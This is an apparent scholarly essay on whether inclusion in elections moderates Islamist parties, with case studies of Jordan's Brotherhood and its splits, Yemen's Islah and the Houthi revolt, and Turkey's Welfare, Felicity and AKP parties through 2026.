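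The party still took part in the 2007 election. Zaki Bani Irshid, the party's secretary-general and a hawk, publicly opposed the decision, a sharp departure from the discipline Schwedler had observed in the 1990s. After the party won only six seats, al-Falahat tried to have the Brotherhood punish the hawks who had undermined the campaign. The Brotherhood's Consultation Council instead removed al-Falahat in 2008, two years before his term ended, and replaced him with a hawk, Hammam Sa'id. Al-Falahat's allies complained that the motion had passed by a single vote when the rules required a two-thirds majority. They appealed to the Brotherhood's leader in Egypt, who did not reverse the decision.

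The party had similar trouble in 2010, when one faction left an adjourned meeting and the other realised it still had a quorum, reopened the meeting and held a vote. According to Schwedler, the party's legal committee later ruled the vote invalid. Members who suspected their opponents of rigging the procedure had much less reason to accept defeat.

Al-Falahat's removal by his own organisation resembles the credibility cost in Buckles's model, because he had led the movement into an election on the regime's terms and gained almost nothing. One Jordanian journalist gave a narrower explanation, that the hawks wanted to escape punishment. Much of the detail comes from al-Falahat himself, who later wrote two books about these conflicts, although Wagemakers found that press reports largely supported his account.

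Wagemakers thinks the hawks' rise was perhaps natural as the regime became more confrontational, which would make repression the immediate cause. The two explanations are compatible, because a policy of cooperation is hardest to defend when it produces nothing. The doves could not show that taking part in legal politics had protected the charity, the arrested deputies or the vote. Jordan's regime was taking things away when it may have needed to give the moderates concessions to show their members, if it wanted them to keep control of the party.

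Leading doves, including Ruhayyil Gharayiba, also defended the 2010 election boycott, so it was not simply a victory for the hawks. Gharayiba would soon be at the centre of the movement's worst split.

### Who left, and why

Almost all the organised departures from the Brotherhood were towards more accommodating groups. If dealing with the regime had destroyed its credibility, angry members should have left for harder-line ones. Some members left after the decision to boycott the 1997 election, and in 2001 disagreement over participation led to the breakaway Islamic Center Party, though other disputes may have contributed. When the Islamic Action Front boycotted the 2013 election, the Islamic Center Party came first among the national lists, with three of the 27 seats. A boycott can therefore lose a party supporters too, especially if another party is ready to take its place on the ballot.

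In November 2012 Gharayiba and others announced a programme of gradual, peaceful reform in cooperation with non-Islamists. They had drafted it at the ZamZam Towers Hotel in Amman, and it became known as the Zamzam initiative. Its supporters insisted they were staying in the Brotherhood, but many members doubted this. Some who liked the programme objected to the number of regime officials at its formal launch in October 2013.

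In April 2014 an internal Brotherhood court expelled Gharayiba and two colleagues for launching the initiative without the leadership's approval. A higher internal court annulled the ruling in August, and several mediators tried to reconcile the two sides. One attempt nearly succeeded, and the three men signed a reconciliation document, but they refused to sign it in front of Sa'id because they thought the ceremony would look like a new oath of loyalty to him.

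By then a larger group of reformers had gathered around Abd al-Majid Dhunaybat, who had led the Brotherhood from 1994 to 2006. They wanted to renew the Brotherhood's legal registration, partly because Egypt and other countries were outlawing their branches. The leadership expelled ten of the reformers in February 2015, including the three from Zamzam. In early March the government licensed Dhunaybat's group as the official Muslim Brotherhood in Jordan. The new society argued that the old one had lost its legal status by failing to register under a 1965 law. With the state's help, it took over the old organisation's headquarters, buildings and land.

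Other members had stayed to mediate between the two sides. The last of them gave up and founded the Partnership and Salvation Party in 2017, a year after Zamzam had become a party. Wagemakers blames the break-up on the leadership's handling of Zamzam. In his view, the old ideological divisions were necessary for it but did not cause it, since they had existed for decades. Disputes about how the Brotherhood made decisions also cut across the division between hawks and doves. Abu Faris, himself a hawk, was the first to complain publicly, in 2012, that Sa'id's circle had become "an organisation within the organisation".

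The reformers also seem to have lost credibility. Officials attended their launch, which made them look like the regime's partners, and the licensed society then used the state to seize property from its former comrades. The society gained buildings this way, but apparently few followers. *The Continued Fragmentation of the Jordanian Brotherhood* (Alnaimat 2018) described the old movement as struggling to avoid isolation. Yet its party won 31 seats in 2024, far more than any of the breakaway groups. The war in Gaza may explain much of that success, but the voters it moved chose the party the state had been pressuring.

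These departures left the hawks in control of what remained, as in the takeover that Bueno de Mesquita describes in armed movements. His model would predict a more militant organisation, but the party ended its boycott in 2016 and ran on joint lists with Christians and other non-members, without its old slogan, "Islam is the solution". The state had just taken the Brotherhood's property and could have closed the party next, so fear is one plausible reason. The hawks may also have found that they needed allies once the members who used to build alliances had left. The takeover did not make the party's behaviour more extreme, though the hawks' beliefs may not have changed.

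### Members who turned to violence

Moderates who leave a movement tend to found parties and publish their reasons, while members who leave for a jihadist group generally do so quietly. The record of splits may therefore omit the departures that matter most to a ruler.

The best-known link between Jordan's Brotherhood and armed jihad is Abdullah Azzam, a preacher of Palestinian origin who belonged to the organisation before he went to Pakistan and recruited Arabs to fight in Afghanistan. He died in November 1989, the month of the election, so he cannot have been reacting to the party's experience of legal politics. The jihadist movement that emerged inside Jordan in the 1990s grew mainly out of Salafi circles and included veterans of Afghanistan. The American Foreign Policy Council's survey *Jordan* describes the regime's long effort to discredit the movement's ideology.

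At least two thousand Jordanians are thought to have fought in Syria and Iraq after 2011. No systematic count seems to exist of how many had been members of the Muslim Brotherhood, and any count would have to be compared with the Brotherhood's share of the population. If 50 of 2,000 recruits, or 2.5 percent, were former members, and the Brotherhood had 10,000 members among 5 million adults, former members would be about twelve times as common among the recruits as members were among adults. Researchers would also have to find out when and why each of the 50 had left. Their cases would support the theory of credibility costs if they joined the Islamic State because the Brotherhood had entered an election, but not if they joined because the police had arrested a relative.

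Some of the violence came from people who were still in the movement. In October 2024, a few weeks after the party's election success, two Jordanians crossed into Israeli-held territory near the Dead Sea and wounded two soldiers before Israeli troops killed them. A spokesman said both men belonged to the movement. Their target was Israel, though, and the Brotherhood had never accepted the peace treaty. Such members saw no conflict between taking part in Jordanian elections and armed struggle against Israel, so they did not need a splinter group.

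### The ban and the Umma Party

The state had been closing the old Brotherhood in stages. It stopped the organisation from operating openly after 2015, and on 15 July 2020 the Court of Cassation ruled that it was dissolved, as Wagemakers (2020) reports in *Why the Qur'an is Less Important to the Jordanian Muslim Brotherhood*, but the group continued to function. In April 2025 the authorities announced the arrest of 16 people they accused of making rockets and drones, and linked some of them to the Brotherhood. The movement denied knowing of a plot and said the suspects had acted individually to support Palestinian fighters. A week later the interior minister banned all the Brotherhood's activities and made membership illegal.

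The party survived by amending its statute in 2026 and dropping "Islamic" from its name to meet a legal requirement, becoming the Umma Party (*umma* means the community or nation). Shortly before Eid al-Adha, in late May, the authorities released some Islamist leaders and activists on bail. *Jordan's Islamists* (2026), a report in Al-Manar, calls this a political reward for the party's compliance. Because the investigations stayed open, the state could reverse the reward at any time, and prosecutors revived some of the cases within weeks.

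On 16 July the election commission removed one of the party's deputies, Hassan al-Riyati, after a court sentenced him to two years in prison, according to Al-Montasaf's *Jordan* (2026). On 25 October a court convicted seven Brotherhood leaders and activists of illegally collecting donations, which the defendants said were for the people of Gaza. *Prison Sentences for Seven Brotherhood Leaders in Jordan* (2026), published by Khaberni, reports that Murad al-Adayleh, the group's former leader, and one other man received six months. The other five, also convicted of breaking money-laundering law, received three years, and all seven could appeal.

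The party's institutions continued to function. Al-Maqar's *Armouti to Lead the Umma Party's Bloc* (2026) reported on the day of the verdicts that the party's deputies had re-elected their leader, Saleh al-Armouti, unopposed. Eight days earlier, the party had chosen a chairman for its Consultation Council, also unopposed, according to Ammon News's *MP Qatawneh elected Umma Party Shura Council chairman unopposed* (2026). The contests of 2008 and 2010 had been bitter, so the lack of rival candidates in 2026 could mean that the party was united or that its members felt too threatened to argue.

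Al-Manar reports that hundreds of activists from the banned Brotherhood have not followed their leaders into the renamed party, mostly for personal reasons but sometimes for political ones. Some insist that the Brotherhood's legitimacy is social and religious, and that no government can grant it or take it away. Others may be afraid, since registering means giving their names to a state that is still arresting their colleagues. Moderate Islamist leaders have asked the authorities for more time and fewer arrests. Officials reply that the law applies now and that they will not permit meetings connected with the banned organisation.

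The state has also changed what party membership means by letting the election commission monitor how a party makes decisions, who may vote in its internal elections and how its internal courts work. This supervision might prevent disputed votes like those of 2008 and 2010. But activists who do not register cannot vote, so they have little reason to feel bound by the party's decisions. In the 1990s Abu Faris could lose an argument and remain inside the movement, but a hard-liner who refuses to register today has no legal organisation to remain in.

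## Yemen: Islah, al-Haqq and the rise of the Houthis

Yemen's main Islamist party, Islah ("reform"), entered legal politics as an ally of the president. When North Yemen united with the socialist South in 1990, President Ali Abdullah Salih, who had ruled the North, had to share power with the Yemeni Socialist Party. According to Al-Monitor's *Yemen's Brotherhood* (2013), Islah's founder, Sheikh Abdullah al-Ahmar, admitted that the party began that September as part of a deal with Salih to oppose the Socialists.

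Al-Ahmar headed the Hashid tribal confederation, and the tribal leaders around him brought Islah popular support, money and ties to Saudi Arabia. The Muslim Brothers did most of the organising. According to *Yemen's Muslim Brotherhood and the perils of powersharing* (Yadav, 2015), they had only a modest following in the big cities and universities, so they needed allies. They found some among Salafi preachers such as Abd al-Majid al-Zindani, although many other Salafis stayed out because they thought that parties divided Muslims.

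These groups wanted different things. *Regime and Periphery in Northern Yemen*, a 2010 RAND study, found that Hashid tribesmen hoped for patronage more than an Islamic state. Some members were not even Sunni. Al-Ahmar's own family traditionally followed Zaydism, a branch of Shia Islam centered in the northern highlands.

### In government with Salih

In the 1980s, before Islah existed, Salih brought al-Ahmar and al-Zindani into his government and put the country's best-known Muslim Brother in charge of the education ministry.

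In 1993, at the first election after unification, Islah won 62 of the 301 seats, six more than the Socialists, and entered a coalition with Salih's party, the General People's Congress. Together, the two northern parties held 185 seats. Yadav argues that their majority alarmed southern leaders and helped cause the civil war of 1994, which the South lost. Before the war, Islah's ideologues had issued religious rulings calling socialism un-Islamic. Armed Islamists then fought for the North. Yadav writes that the Muslim Brothers were not the driving force behind these fighters, but lacked the capacity, and perhaps the will, to restrain their violence in the South.

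Islah won 53 seats in 1997 and about 45 in 2003. It lost seats in 1997 even though its share of the vote rose from 17 to 23 percent, a rise partly due to the Socialists' boycott of the election. The candidate with the most votes won each district, which favoured the largest party. In 1997 the ruling General People's Congress won 62 percent of the seats with 43 percent of the vote. In 2003, according to the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, it won 76.1 percent with 57.8 percent. The centre also blames poor coordination among the opposition parties and notes the ruling party's skill at using state benefits to win tribal support.

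Islah's ministers began to resign after the 1997 election in protest at Salih's growing power, but not all of the party moved into opposition. When Salih ran for president in 1999, Islah's leader, al-Ahmar, and its most famous preacher, al-Zindani, endorsed him despite loud objections from the Muslim Brothers, who included many of the party's organisers.

### Why Islah as a whole did not moderate

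These divisions are central to Schwedler's explanation of why Islah did not moderate in the 1990s, while Jordan's Islamic Action Front did. Islah had considerable reason to cooperate with other parties after its alliance with the ruling party began to deteriorate in 1994. But according to Schwedler, its factions never substantively debated what the party's core beliefs allowed, so the party had no shared religious justification for cooperation to offer its members.

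Such a debate would have been hard to hold, because no faction needed the others' approval. The tribal leaders had their own money and access to Salih. Al-Zindani ran a university, and other Salafis aligned with Islah taught in religious institutes outside the party's control. Unlike a Jordanian hard-liner who had lost a vote, a Salafi in Islah could ignore a decision he disliked and keep preaching.

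The party's origins suggest another reason. Islah could obtain ministries and protection from Salih without winning over secular voters or reassuring its rivals. The Salafis gained a great deal from this arrangement because Islah's good relations with the ruling party helped them resist leftist demands for state supervision of their teaching. A break with Salih would have put their schools at risk, so Islah's members with the most rigid beliefs also had a strong practical reason to oppose an alliance with the left.

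Islah's founders were already inside the regime, and they helped Salih weaken another party. The case is therefore a poor test of what happens when a ruler admits a radical party he had excluded. It is better evidence that a share of power need not moderate a party if the ruler wants its help against someone else.

Some members did change. Yadav retells a Yemeni feminist's story about a well-known leader from the Brotherhood faction who once helped block a bus taking female students to a gender studies centre at Sanaa University. Less than a decade later, he threatened to resign unless the whole party adopted his faction's more progressive positions on women. This is one person's recollection and doesn't establish how common such changes were, but it illustrates how judging Islah as a whole can miss them.

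### The alliance with the Socialists

By the early 2000s, many of the Brothers' student activists had become prominent in professional associations, where they regularly met leftists who also wanted to limit Salih's power. Jarallah Omar, a Socialist leader, was among those who wanted his party and Islah to work together. In December 2002 a gunman shot him dead at Islah's party conference. Yadav thinks this killing and the changed international climate after the attacks of September 2001 were decisive in pushing the Brothers towards an alliance that might contain both Salih and the Salafi right.

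The alliance, the Joint Meeting Parties, had six members, including Islah, the Socialists and al-Haqq, a small Zaydi party founded to oppose Islah. The members disagreed on much, so they concentrated on procedural reform, decentralisation and corruption.

Schwedler had studied Islah in the 1990s, so the alliance does not contradict her findings. But it raises the question of whether cooperation changed the Brothers or only revealed views they already held. Browers, who studied the alliance in detail, favours the second possibility. Yadav's account partly supports this, because the Brothers had begun working with other parties in the late 1990s without support from senior tribal and Salafi figures. By then they had also begun to turn against Salih, so they may have cooperated as much out of disappointment with him as because of new ideas.

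The alliance worsened Islah's internal divisions. Some Salafis responded with campaigns of *takfir* (declaring other Muslims unbelievers), and others set up a rival body that connected Islah's Salafis with the ruling party. Salih's officials encouraged these quarrels. Some Brothers moved closer to their new allies for protection, while others refused to support opposition policies they privately favoured, for fear of driving the Salafis away. After al-Ahmar died in 2007, a formal split seemed possible.

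The Brothers also had to put so much effort into holding the alliance together in the capital that they neglected their supporters in the rest of the country. Leaders can therefore lose credibility by making a deal with the ruler's other opponents, much as they can by making one with the ruler.

In 2009 the alliance agreed to postpone that year's parliamentary election, partly because of Islah's internal conflicts. Yadav believes this further damaged the Brothers' credibility, because it closed a legal channel for complaints against Salih just as protest was growing outside the parties. The uprising of 2011 began before the postponed election was held.

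### Al-Haqq and Hussein al-Houthi

Zaydi imams ruled the northern highlands for centuries until a revolution created a republic in 1962. The imams came from the *sada*, families that trace their descent to the Prophet Muhammad. According to a Middle East Institute article on the Houthis' rise, the sada were still looking for a place in the republic when Yemen united. Some joined Salih's party, some devoted themselves to religious revival, and others formed al-Haqq ("truth"). Al-Haqq won 0.8 percent of the vote and two seats in 1993, and lost both seats in 1997.

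Hussein al-Houthi, the son of a prominent Zaydi cleric, held one of the seats for those four years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Huthi Rebels*. The other deputy, Abdullah al-Ruzami, also became a leading figure in the revolt. An encyclopedia entry, *Party of Truth (Yemen)*, reports that both deputies distanced themselves from al-Haqq because they considered it "elitist and co-opted" by Salih's regime. The entry names Hussein's father, Badreddin, instead of Hussein, apparently by mistake, so it is uncertain evidence of what Hussein thought.

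Other accounts of his departure give more weight to the 1994 war. According to WikiShia's *Hussein Badreddin al-Houthi*, he called for reconciliation between North and South, refused to support the government's war and later declined to return to parliament. WordDisk's *Hussein al Houthi* adds that the government targeted al-Haqq for siding with the southern separatists and that he fled abroad, allegedly to Syria and then Iran. He broke with the party after he came back. These explanations are compatible, since a deputy who has seen the state punish his party over a war may well decide that a seat in parliament is worth little.

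Hussein turned to the Believing Youth, a Zaydi educational network in the northern city of Saada. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) reports that Zaydi religious leaders set up the network in 1992 to teach young people about their faith, and that Hussein joined only in 1999 and then changed its role dramatically, though several other accounts call him its founder. If Carnegie is right, the network was a year old when al-Haqq won its first seats, so disappointment with parliament cannot explain why it began. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Salih supported the movement for a time, so even if the two deputies objected to al-Haqq's ties with the regime, they went on to lead a movement that had also taken Salih's help.

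In 2004 Hussein refused to surrender for questioning, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Yemen's Huthi Movement in the Wake of the Arab Spring*, and government forces killed him after a long battle. Fighting resumed the next spring. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the Second Houthi Rebellion in Yemen* traces the new tension to March 2005, when his father returned to Saada after Salih refused to meet him about releasing prisoners. The government fought the movement, which took the family's name, for several more years without defeating it.

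### What caused the revolt

Al-Haqq's only two deputies both became rebel leaders, which is the best evidence that disappointment with legal politics caused the revolt. But a party with 0.8 percent of the vote cannot have raised the hopes of many Zaydis, and most of the people who later fought had probably never supported it. Al-Haqq itself remained a legal party and joined the alliance with Islah and the Socialists. Hussein's experience in parliament may explain why he no longer wanted a seat, but not why thousands of people followed him or why the fighting began seven years after he had left.

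The spread of Salafism explains more about the movement's origins. In the 1980s and 1990s, the government promoted Salafi teaching from Saudi Arabia in the Zaydi heartland. *Regime and Periphery in Northern Yemen* argues that differences between Zaydis and Sunnis had seldom been about doctrine, and that governments could exploit them politically only after Salafism arrived. Al-Haqq responded to this pressure by contesting elections, and the Believing Youth by teaching. But the pressure was already old by 2004, so something else must have turned the Believing Youth from a teaching network into an army.

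Repression fits the timing better. The Middle East Institute article describes Hussein urging his followers to buy weapons for self-defence as the state continued to repress Zaydism. The war started with an attempt to detain him, and a dispute over prisoners preceded the second round. The state may also have widened the revolt by using Hashid tribesmen against the rebels, and the RAND study warned that Islah could supply fighters who would make the conflict harder to contain. Some Sunni tribes joined the Houthis to avenge their own grievances against the government, which neither Zaydi revivalism nor al-Haqq's failure can explain.

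According to the government, a small group of religious extremists took up arms first and the state responded. Lucas Winter, writing for the Middle East Policy Council, notes that a full media blackout and heavy propaganda from both sides made it hard to establish the facts. If Hussein's followers were already arming for a revolt, some apparent causes of the war were reactions to those preparations.

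Other writers emphasize Iran's influence. A second Middle East Institute article argues that Salih's republic did not exclude Zaydis, since Salih was one himself and al-Haqq sat in parliament. It blames a small group of Zaydi families who had lost their influence and wanted to repeat Iran's 1979 revolution. The Combating Terrorism Center similarly describes the Houthi family as enthusiastic followers of Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader. This may explain the leaders' aims, but it explains the timing less well, because they had admired Iran for 25 years before the war. Salih's own religion also does not show that Zaydi clerics were free from pressure. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 came closer to the outbreak and may have made the leaders' hostility to the United States more popular.

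Local records could distinguish between these explanations better than the leaders' biographies can. If Salafi expansion drove recruitment, the movement should have grown fastest near new Salafi schools before 2004. If repression drove it, recruits should have come mainly from villages that had recently suffered arrests or shelling. If disappointment with legal politics drove it, an unusual number of recruits should have been former al-Haqq activists. The existing evidence suggests that Salafi expansion created the movement and that repression made it a large armed one. Disappointment with parliament probably mattered most for Hussein.

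Salih's favours to one religious movement threatened another, so including Islah helped to create a hostile faction outside it, the Houthis. Josua's work would lead one to expect this side effect of inclusion. The Houthis were not a splinter of Islah, and there is no sign that they grew by recruiting its disillusioned members.

### The transition deal of 2011

When protests spread from Tunisia and Egypt in January 2011, the Joint Meeting Parties demonstrated in pink to show that they wanted reform rather than revolution. Young activists outside the parties wanted Salih gone. The Brothers joined these activists in the protest squares but did not lead them.

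Foreign mediators nevertheless treated the organised opposition as the voice of the Yemeni people. The Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab monarchies led by Saudi Arabia, backed an agreement under which Salih would give up the presidency in return for immunity for himself and his associates. His party and the Joint Meeting Parties would share the cabinet. Yadav judges that Islah gained more from the deal than anyone except Salih and his circle. Islah joined the new government that December.

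Protesters turned on the Joint Meeting Parties once they learned about the immunity. The agreement barred challenges to its terms in state institutions, so its opponents had to protest in the streets. In December, tens of thousands of people walked 264 kilometres to Sanaa in four days to protest against the immunity law. The Brothers had campaigned for years to make Salih accountable, but had now signed a deal that protected him from prosecution. Yadav calls this "an acute credibility challenge". She adds that Islah, as part of the government, had a substantive role in suppressing dissent, including by using force against unarmed protesters.

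No one knows how many supporters Islah lost, because Yemen held no parliamentary election after the deal and Islah held no internal elections, at least until 2015. Its popular support had also declined during the 2000s, so the deal cannot be the only cause. But the protesters' anger began when they learned of a specific concession, which is better evidence that the deal damaged Islah's credibility than a later fall in votes would be. The benefits of office that came with the deal did help Islah's leaders keep the party's factions together.

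Islah also faced pressure from its right. In June 2012 some Salafis founded the Rashad Union. Because it had no part in the government, it could outbid Islah by taking harder positions. Both parties sent delegates to the National Dialogue Conference, which was meant to settle questions the transition deal had left open. Islah's delegates took more divisive positions there on sharia, women's rights and religious freedom than the Muslim Brothers did in the cabinet.

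The Houthis had joined the protests against Salih but received no share of the government. They took seats at the conference, where they argued with Islah's delegates over the future of Saada, but continued to fight government forces and Islah's allies in the north, as the Counter Extremism Project's *Houthis* (2021) and Yadav both describe. When the conference ended, they lost their only formal voice in the transition and then demanded that the parties renegotiate the whole agreement. They could attack an unpopular government without answering for its actions, which Islah could no longer do.

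The Houthis captured Sanaa in September 2014 and announced the dissolution of parliament the following February. They detained senior Muslim Brothers but did not target Sunnis in general, which supports Yadav's view that Islah's outsized share of power was a large part of their grievance. Their objections to the deal were not entirely principled, however, since they took the capital with help from forces loyal to Salih, whom the immunity law had protected.

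By 2015 much of Islah's leadership was in exile and depended on a Saudi-led military coalition to restore it to power. The Brothers had long rejected violence in domestic politics, but the agreement that brought them into government had left them few ways to return to office without force.

### Islah and the Houthis in 2026

Islah still supports the internationally recognised government, whose temporary capital is Aden. In July 2026 the government's leader, Rashad al-Alimi, called on Yemenis to unite for a battle to end Houthi rule, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Al-Alimi Urges Total Unity for the Battle of Reclaiming Yemeni State* (2026). The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reported that Islah pledged in September to keep backing the government against the Houthis.

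Islah's rivals doubt its loyalty. Yakın Doğu Haber's *Islah Partisi Sanaa ile anlaşma mı yaptı?* (2026), from a Turkish website whose headlines favour the Houthis, describes accusations that Islah kept quiet during the fighting around the city of Taiz because it had made a deal with the authorities in Sanaa. This is only an allegation, but protesters made the same kind of charge about Islah and Salih in 2011.

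By 22 September, the Houthis had taken the western coast and were fighting for Taiz and Marib, two government strongholds, according to Ynetnews' *‘If they fall, it’s game over’* (2026). Capturing Marib would give them access to Yemen's largest oil and gas fields. Government troops with Saudi air support recaptured key positions on the Bab el-Mandeb Strait on 5 October, according to Ghobari and Azhari's *Yemeni government forces advance on Bab el-Mandeb Strait* (2026). The troops withdrew in mid-November. The government said it needed them to defend Aden and relieve Taiz, while the Houthis said they had driven the troops out, according to Anadolu's *Yemeni army says troops regrouping to break Houthi siege of Taiz* (2026). Taiz was still under siege on 3 December, when Asharq Al-Awsat's *42 Countries and Organizations Call for an End to the Houthi Siege* (2026) reported an appeal to the UN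 Security Council to reopen the city's main roads.

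## Turkey: Islamist and Kurdish parties between bans and power

Turkey's Islamists, unlike Islah, entered politics against the wishes of the state, whose army and courts enforced a secular constitution. Between 1971 and 2001 the state closed four of their parties, and each time their movement, National Outlook, founded another. Necmettin Erbakan led the movement until he died in 2011, working through aides whenever he was barred from politics. Yilmaz (2011), in *Understanding Islamist Moderation*, compares the six parties that came out of the movement. Only the AKP, the last in the table, gave up the Islamist programme.

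| Party | Founded | Best result in a general election | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Order | 1970 | None contested | Constitutional Court closed it in 1971 |
| National Salvation | 1972 | 11.8% (1973) | Military rulers closed all parties in 1981 |
| Welfare | 1983 | 21.4% (1995) | Constitutional Court closed it in 1998 |
| Virtue | 1997 | 15.4% (1999) | Constitutional Court closed it in 2001 |
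| Felicity | 2001 | 2.5% (2002) | Still legal |
| AKP | 2001 | 49.8% (2011) | In government since 2002 |

### Welfare in government

Welfare came first in the December 1995 election but did not win a majority. Erbakan pressed corruption allegations against Tansu Çiller, the leader of the centre-right True Path Party, and dropped them when she agreed to a coalition. He became prime minister in June 1996.

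Erbakan had promised to abolish interest and break with Israel. In office he dropped both promises, gave in to the generals' demand for better relations with Israel, and visited the mausoleum of Kemal Atatürk, founder of the secular republic. According to Yilmaz, Welfare's grassroots were becoming more radical and more unhappy about the economy, and some of Erbakan's other actions undid the moderate image. He received leaders of outlawed religious brotherhoods, although Welfare said the guests at one disputed dinner were state religious officials and theologians. A leader who gives up much of his programme may have little except symbols to offer his activists, and in Turkey those symbols alarmed the army.

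On 31 January 1997 the Islamist mayor of Sincan, a town near Ankara, held a rally for the Palestinian cause. The crowd shouted slogans for Hamas and Hezbollah, and the Iranian ambassador criticised Turkish secularism. Four days later the army drove armoured vehicles through the town. On 28 February the generals on the National Security Council handed the government 18 measures against Islamic fundamentalism. One extended compulsory schooling from five years to eight, to keep graduates of the schools for prayer leaders out of secular professions. Erbakan resisted signing until 13 March and then did little to carry the measures out. He resigned on 18 June, after some of Çiller's ministers had deserted the coalition.

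By then the chief prosecutor had asked the Constitutional Court to close Welfare. The European Court of Human Rights' *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003) sets out the case. The prosecutor cited Erbakan's proposal that people should live under the law of their own religious community, and a 1994 speech in which he asked his deputies to consider whether the change they sought would be "peaceful or violent". Welfare replied that it had expelled three deputies whose speeches the prosecutor had quoted. In Kalyvas's account, similar expulsions helped reassure the Belgian Liberals. But Welfare acted only after the prosecutor had complained, and much of the evidence came from Erbakan himself.

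Turkey's Constitutional Court closed the Welfare Party on 16 January 1998, banned Erbakan from politics for five years and transferred the party's assets to the Treasury. A week earlier, it had struck down a rule that required members to have criminal convictions before it could treat a party as a centre of illegal activity. The ban therefore gave parties little guidance on how to stay legal. Welfare challenged the ban at the European Court of Human Rights, where three of the seven judges who first heard the case called the punishment disproportionate. They also noted the undisputed claim that Welfare was the fifteenth party the Turkish court had dissolved. The European court's Grand Chamber upheld the ban unanimously in 2003.

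### Bans, voters and factions

Voters gave Welfare little reason to moderate. Its vote rose from 4.4 percent in the local elections of 1984 to 21.4 percent in 1995 on an openly Islamist platform, and a poll in January 1997 put it at 38 percent. After the 1980 coup, the generals required parties to win 10 percent of the national vote to enter parliament. Downs's argument, which takes voters' opinions as given, implies that a small party facing this hurdle should move towards the centre. Welfare instead tried to change voters' opinions by putting individual members in charge of single streets and even buildings, and sending them to weddings and funerals.

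The closures of 1971 and 1981 had not moderated the movement either. It returned with much the same aims, although Erbakan had spent time in prison after the coup. Yilmaz attributes this to the state punishing Islamist politicians while promoting Islam. In 1971 the Constitutional Court closed National Order partly because it had called for compulsory religious classes. Ten years later the generals announced such classes themselves, in an effort to make the young less political. They also tolerated the outlawed brotherhoods. After February 1997, by contrast, the state confronted Islamic schools and businesses as well as politicians, so many more of the movement's supporters had something to lose.

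Repression still did not moderate everyone. Welfare had two factions: Erbakan's "traditionalists", who wanted to campaign only among religious voters, and the "innovationists", led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the mayor of Istanbul, who wanted to recruit from all walks of life. Yilmaz has good evidence that the innovationists were no milder in their aims, though other accounts often call them moderates. When they canvassed in bars, they said that people in an Islamic society would no longer feel the need to drink, without promising either to ban alcohol or to leave drinking to personal choice. They fiercely criticised Erbakan's compromises with the secular state. In July 1996 Erdoğan told the newspaper *Milliyet* that he considered democracy a means and not an end.

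The ban on Erbakan brought this rivalry into the open. In May 2000 Abdullah Gül, an innovationist, ran for the leadership of Virtue, Welfare's successor, and lost to Erbakan's candidate. After the court closed Virtue in June 2001, the traditionalists founded Felicity and the innovationists founded the AKP. Both factions had experienced the same repression and faced the same electorate, so neither factor alone can explain why only the AKP accepted secularism and called itself a conservative democratic party. Yilmaz argues that taking part in elections is unlikely to moderate a party unless a rival faction can use electoral incentives to gain power inside it. The ban may have mattered most because it weakened Erbakan, who had kept the innovationists from gaining that power.

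In November 2002 the AKP won 34.3 percent of the vote but about two-thirds of the seats, because most other parties fell below the threshold. Felicity took about 2.5 percent. A financial crisis the year before had discredited the governing parties, so the AKP might have done well even without moderating. Moderation may have helped indirectly. Steuer (2023), in *On Islamist Parties and the Inclusion-Moderation Hypothesis*, summarises research by Feryaz Ocakli, who found that moderation attracted centrist local notables, who then brought their own voters to the party, but did not attract more voters in itself.

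On this evidence, exclusion triggered the moderation, but only because the exclusion was incomplete. Welfare's deputies moved to Virtue and stayed in parliament, and Erdoğan, who had served a prison sentence in 1999 for reciting a poem at a rally, could still found a party. The innovationists had reason to hope that the army would tolerate a milder party, unlike Algeria's Islamists after the army there cancelled the election they were winning.

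Secular Turks may have changed too. Berna Turam, whose work Schwedler reviews, found that a growing number of them had become more accepting of Islamic politicians since the late 1990s. The AKP may therefore not have needed to moderate as much as it seems to have done.

### The paradox of moderation

Even if the AKP had sincerely changed, Turkey would not necessarily have become more democratic. In *Muslim Reformers in Iran and Turkey*, Tezcür compares the party with Iran's Reform Front and argues that the conciliatory tactics both adopted may have held democracy back, the paradox of moderation introduced earlier.

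Both parties faced unelected opponents, the generals and judges in Turkey and the clerics in Iran, who could block their reforms or remove them from politics. To survive, each party dropped some of the reforms these opponents most feared. Each also gave up confrontation, its main way of putting pressure on them when they refused reforms. The unelected rulers could then tolerate an opposition that no longer threatened them, while its presence in parliament made the system look more open than it was.

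*Muslim Reformers in Iran and Turkey, The Paradox of Moderation* (Hermansen 2012), a review of Tezcür's book, describes how this worked in Iran. The reformers did well in the 2000 elections, but the authorities kept closing newspapers and arresting activists, and disqualified many reform candidates in 2004. Over time, the reformers also became alienated from women's groups, students and workers, who might have pressured the regime from outside parliament.

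To show that moderation was to blame, Tezcür would need to know what a more confrontational opposition would have achieved. Iran's Green Movement offers a rough comparison. It held mass protests in 2009 after an election it called rigged, and the government suppressed it. Confrontation also failed, so the regime's strength may explain both defeats better than the reformers' caution does.

Turkey fits the paradox differently. In his 2010 book, Tezcür criticised the AKP for increasingly accommodating the "guardians" of the republic and for becoming hierarchical and authoritarian internally. Within a few years, the AKP had broken the guardians' power. Its earlier caution had not preserved them, as the paradox suggests it would, and may have kept the party legal until it was strong enough to defeat them. But Turkey did not become a democracy as a result. Tezcür was right that a party's moderation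 and a state's democratisation are separate, and his criticism of the AKP's internal hierarchy has held up better than his worry about its deference to the army.

### Support for democracy among Turkish Islamists

The article *Islamists, democracy and Turkey* tests the inclusion–moderation hypothesis with World Values Survey data from Turkey, supplemented by interviews with senior members of Islamist parties and communities. It uses ordinary least squares regression, which estimates how an attitude varies with one characteristic of the respondents when other measured characteristics are held constant. Islamists developed more positive attitudes towards electoral democracy to the extent that they were allowed to share power. But their support seemed fragmented and provisional, and owed more to pragmatism than to principle.

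This supports only a weak form of the hypothesis. Suppose an Islamist rates elections 5 out of 10 while the courts are closing her party and 8 after it has taken office. She may have come to value democracy, or she may just like a system that lets her side win. Her rating after her party had lost would show which. The World Values Survey also interviews different people in each round, so the average rating among Islamists could rise because the group's membership changed, even if nobody's views did.

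The AKP's reaction to electoral defeats also suggests that its support for democracy is conditional. When it narrowly lost the Istanbul mayoral election in 2019, it challenged the result, and the election council ordered a new vote. The party lost the second vote by a much wider margin and gave up control of the city. In March 2025, police arrested the winner, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on corruption charges, days before the main opposition party was due to name him its presidential candidate.

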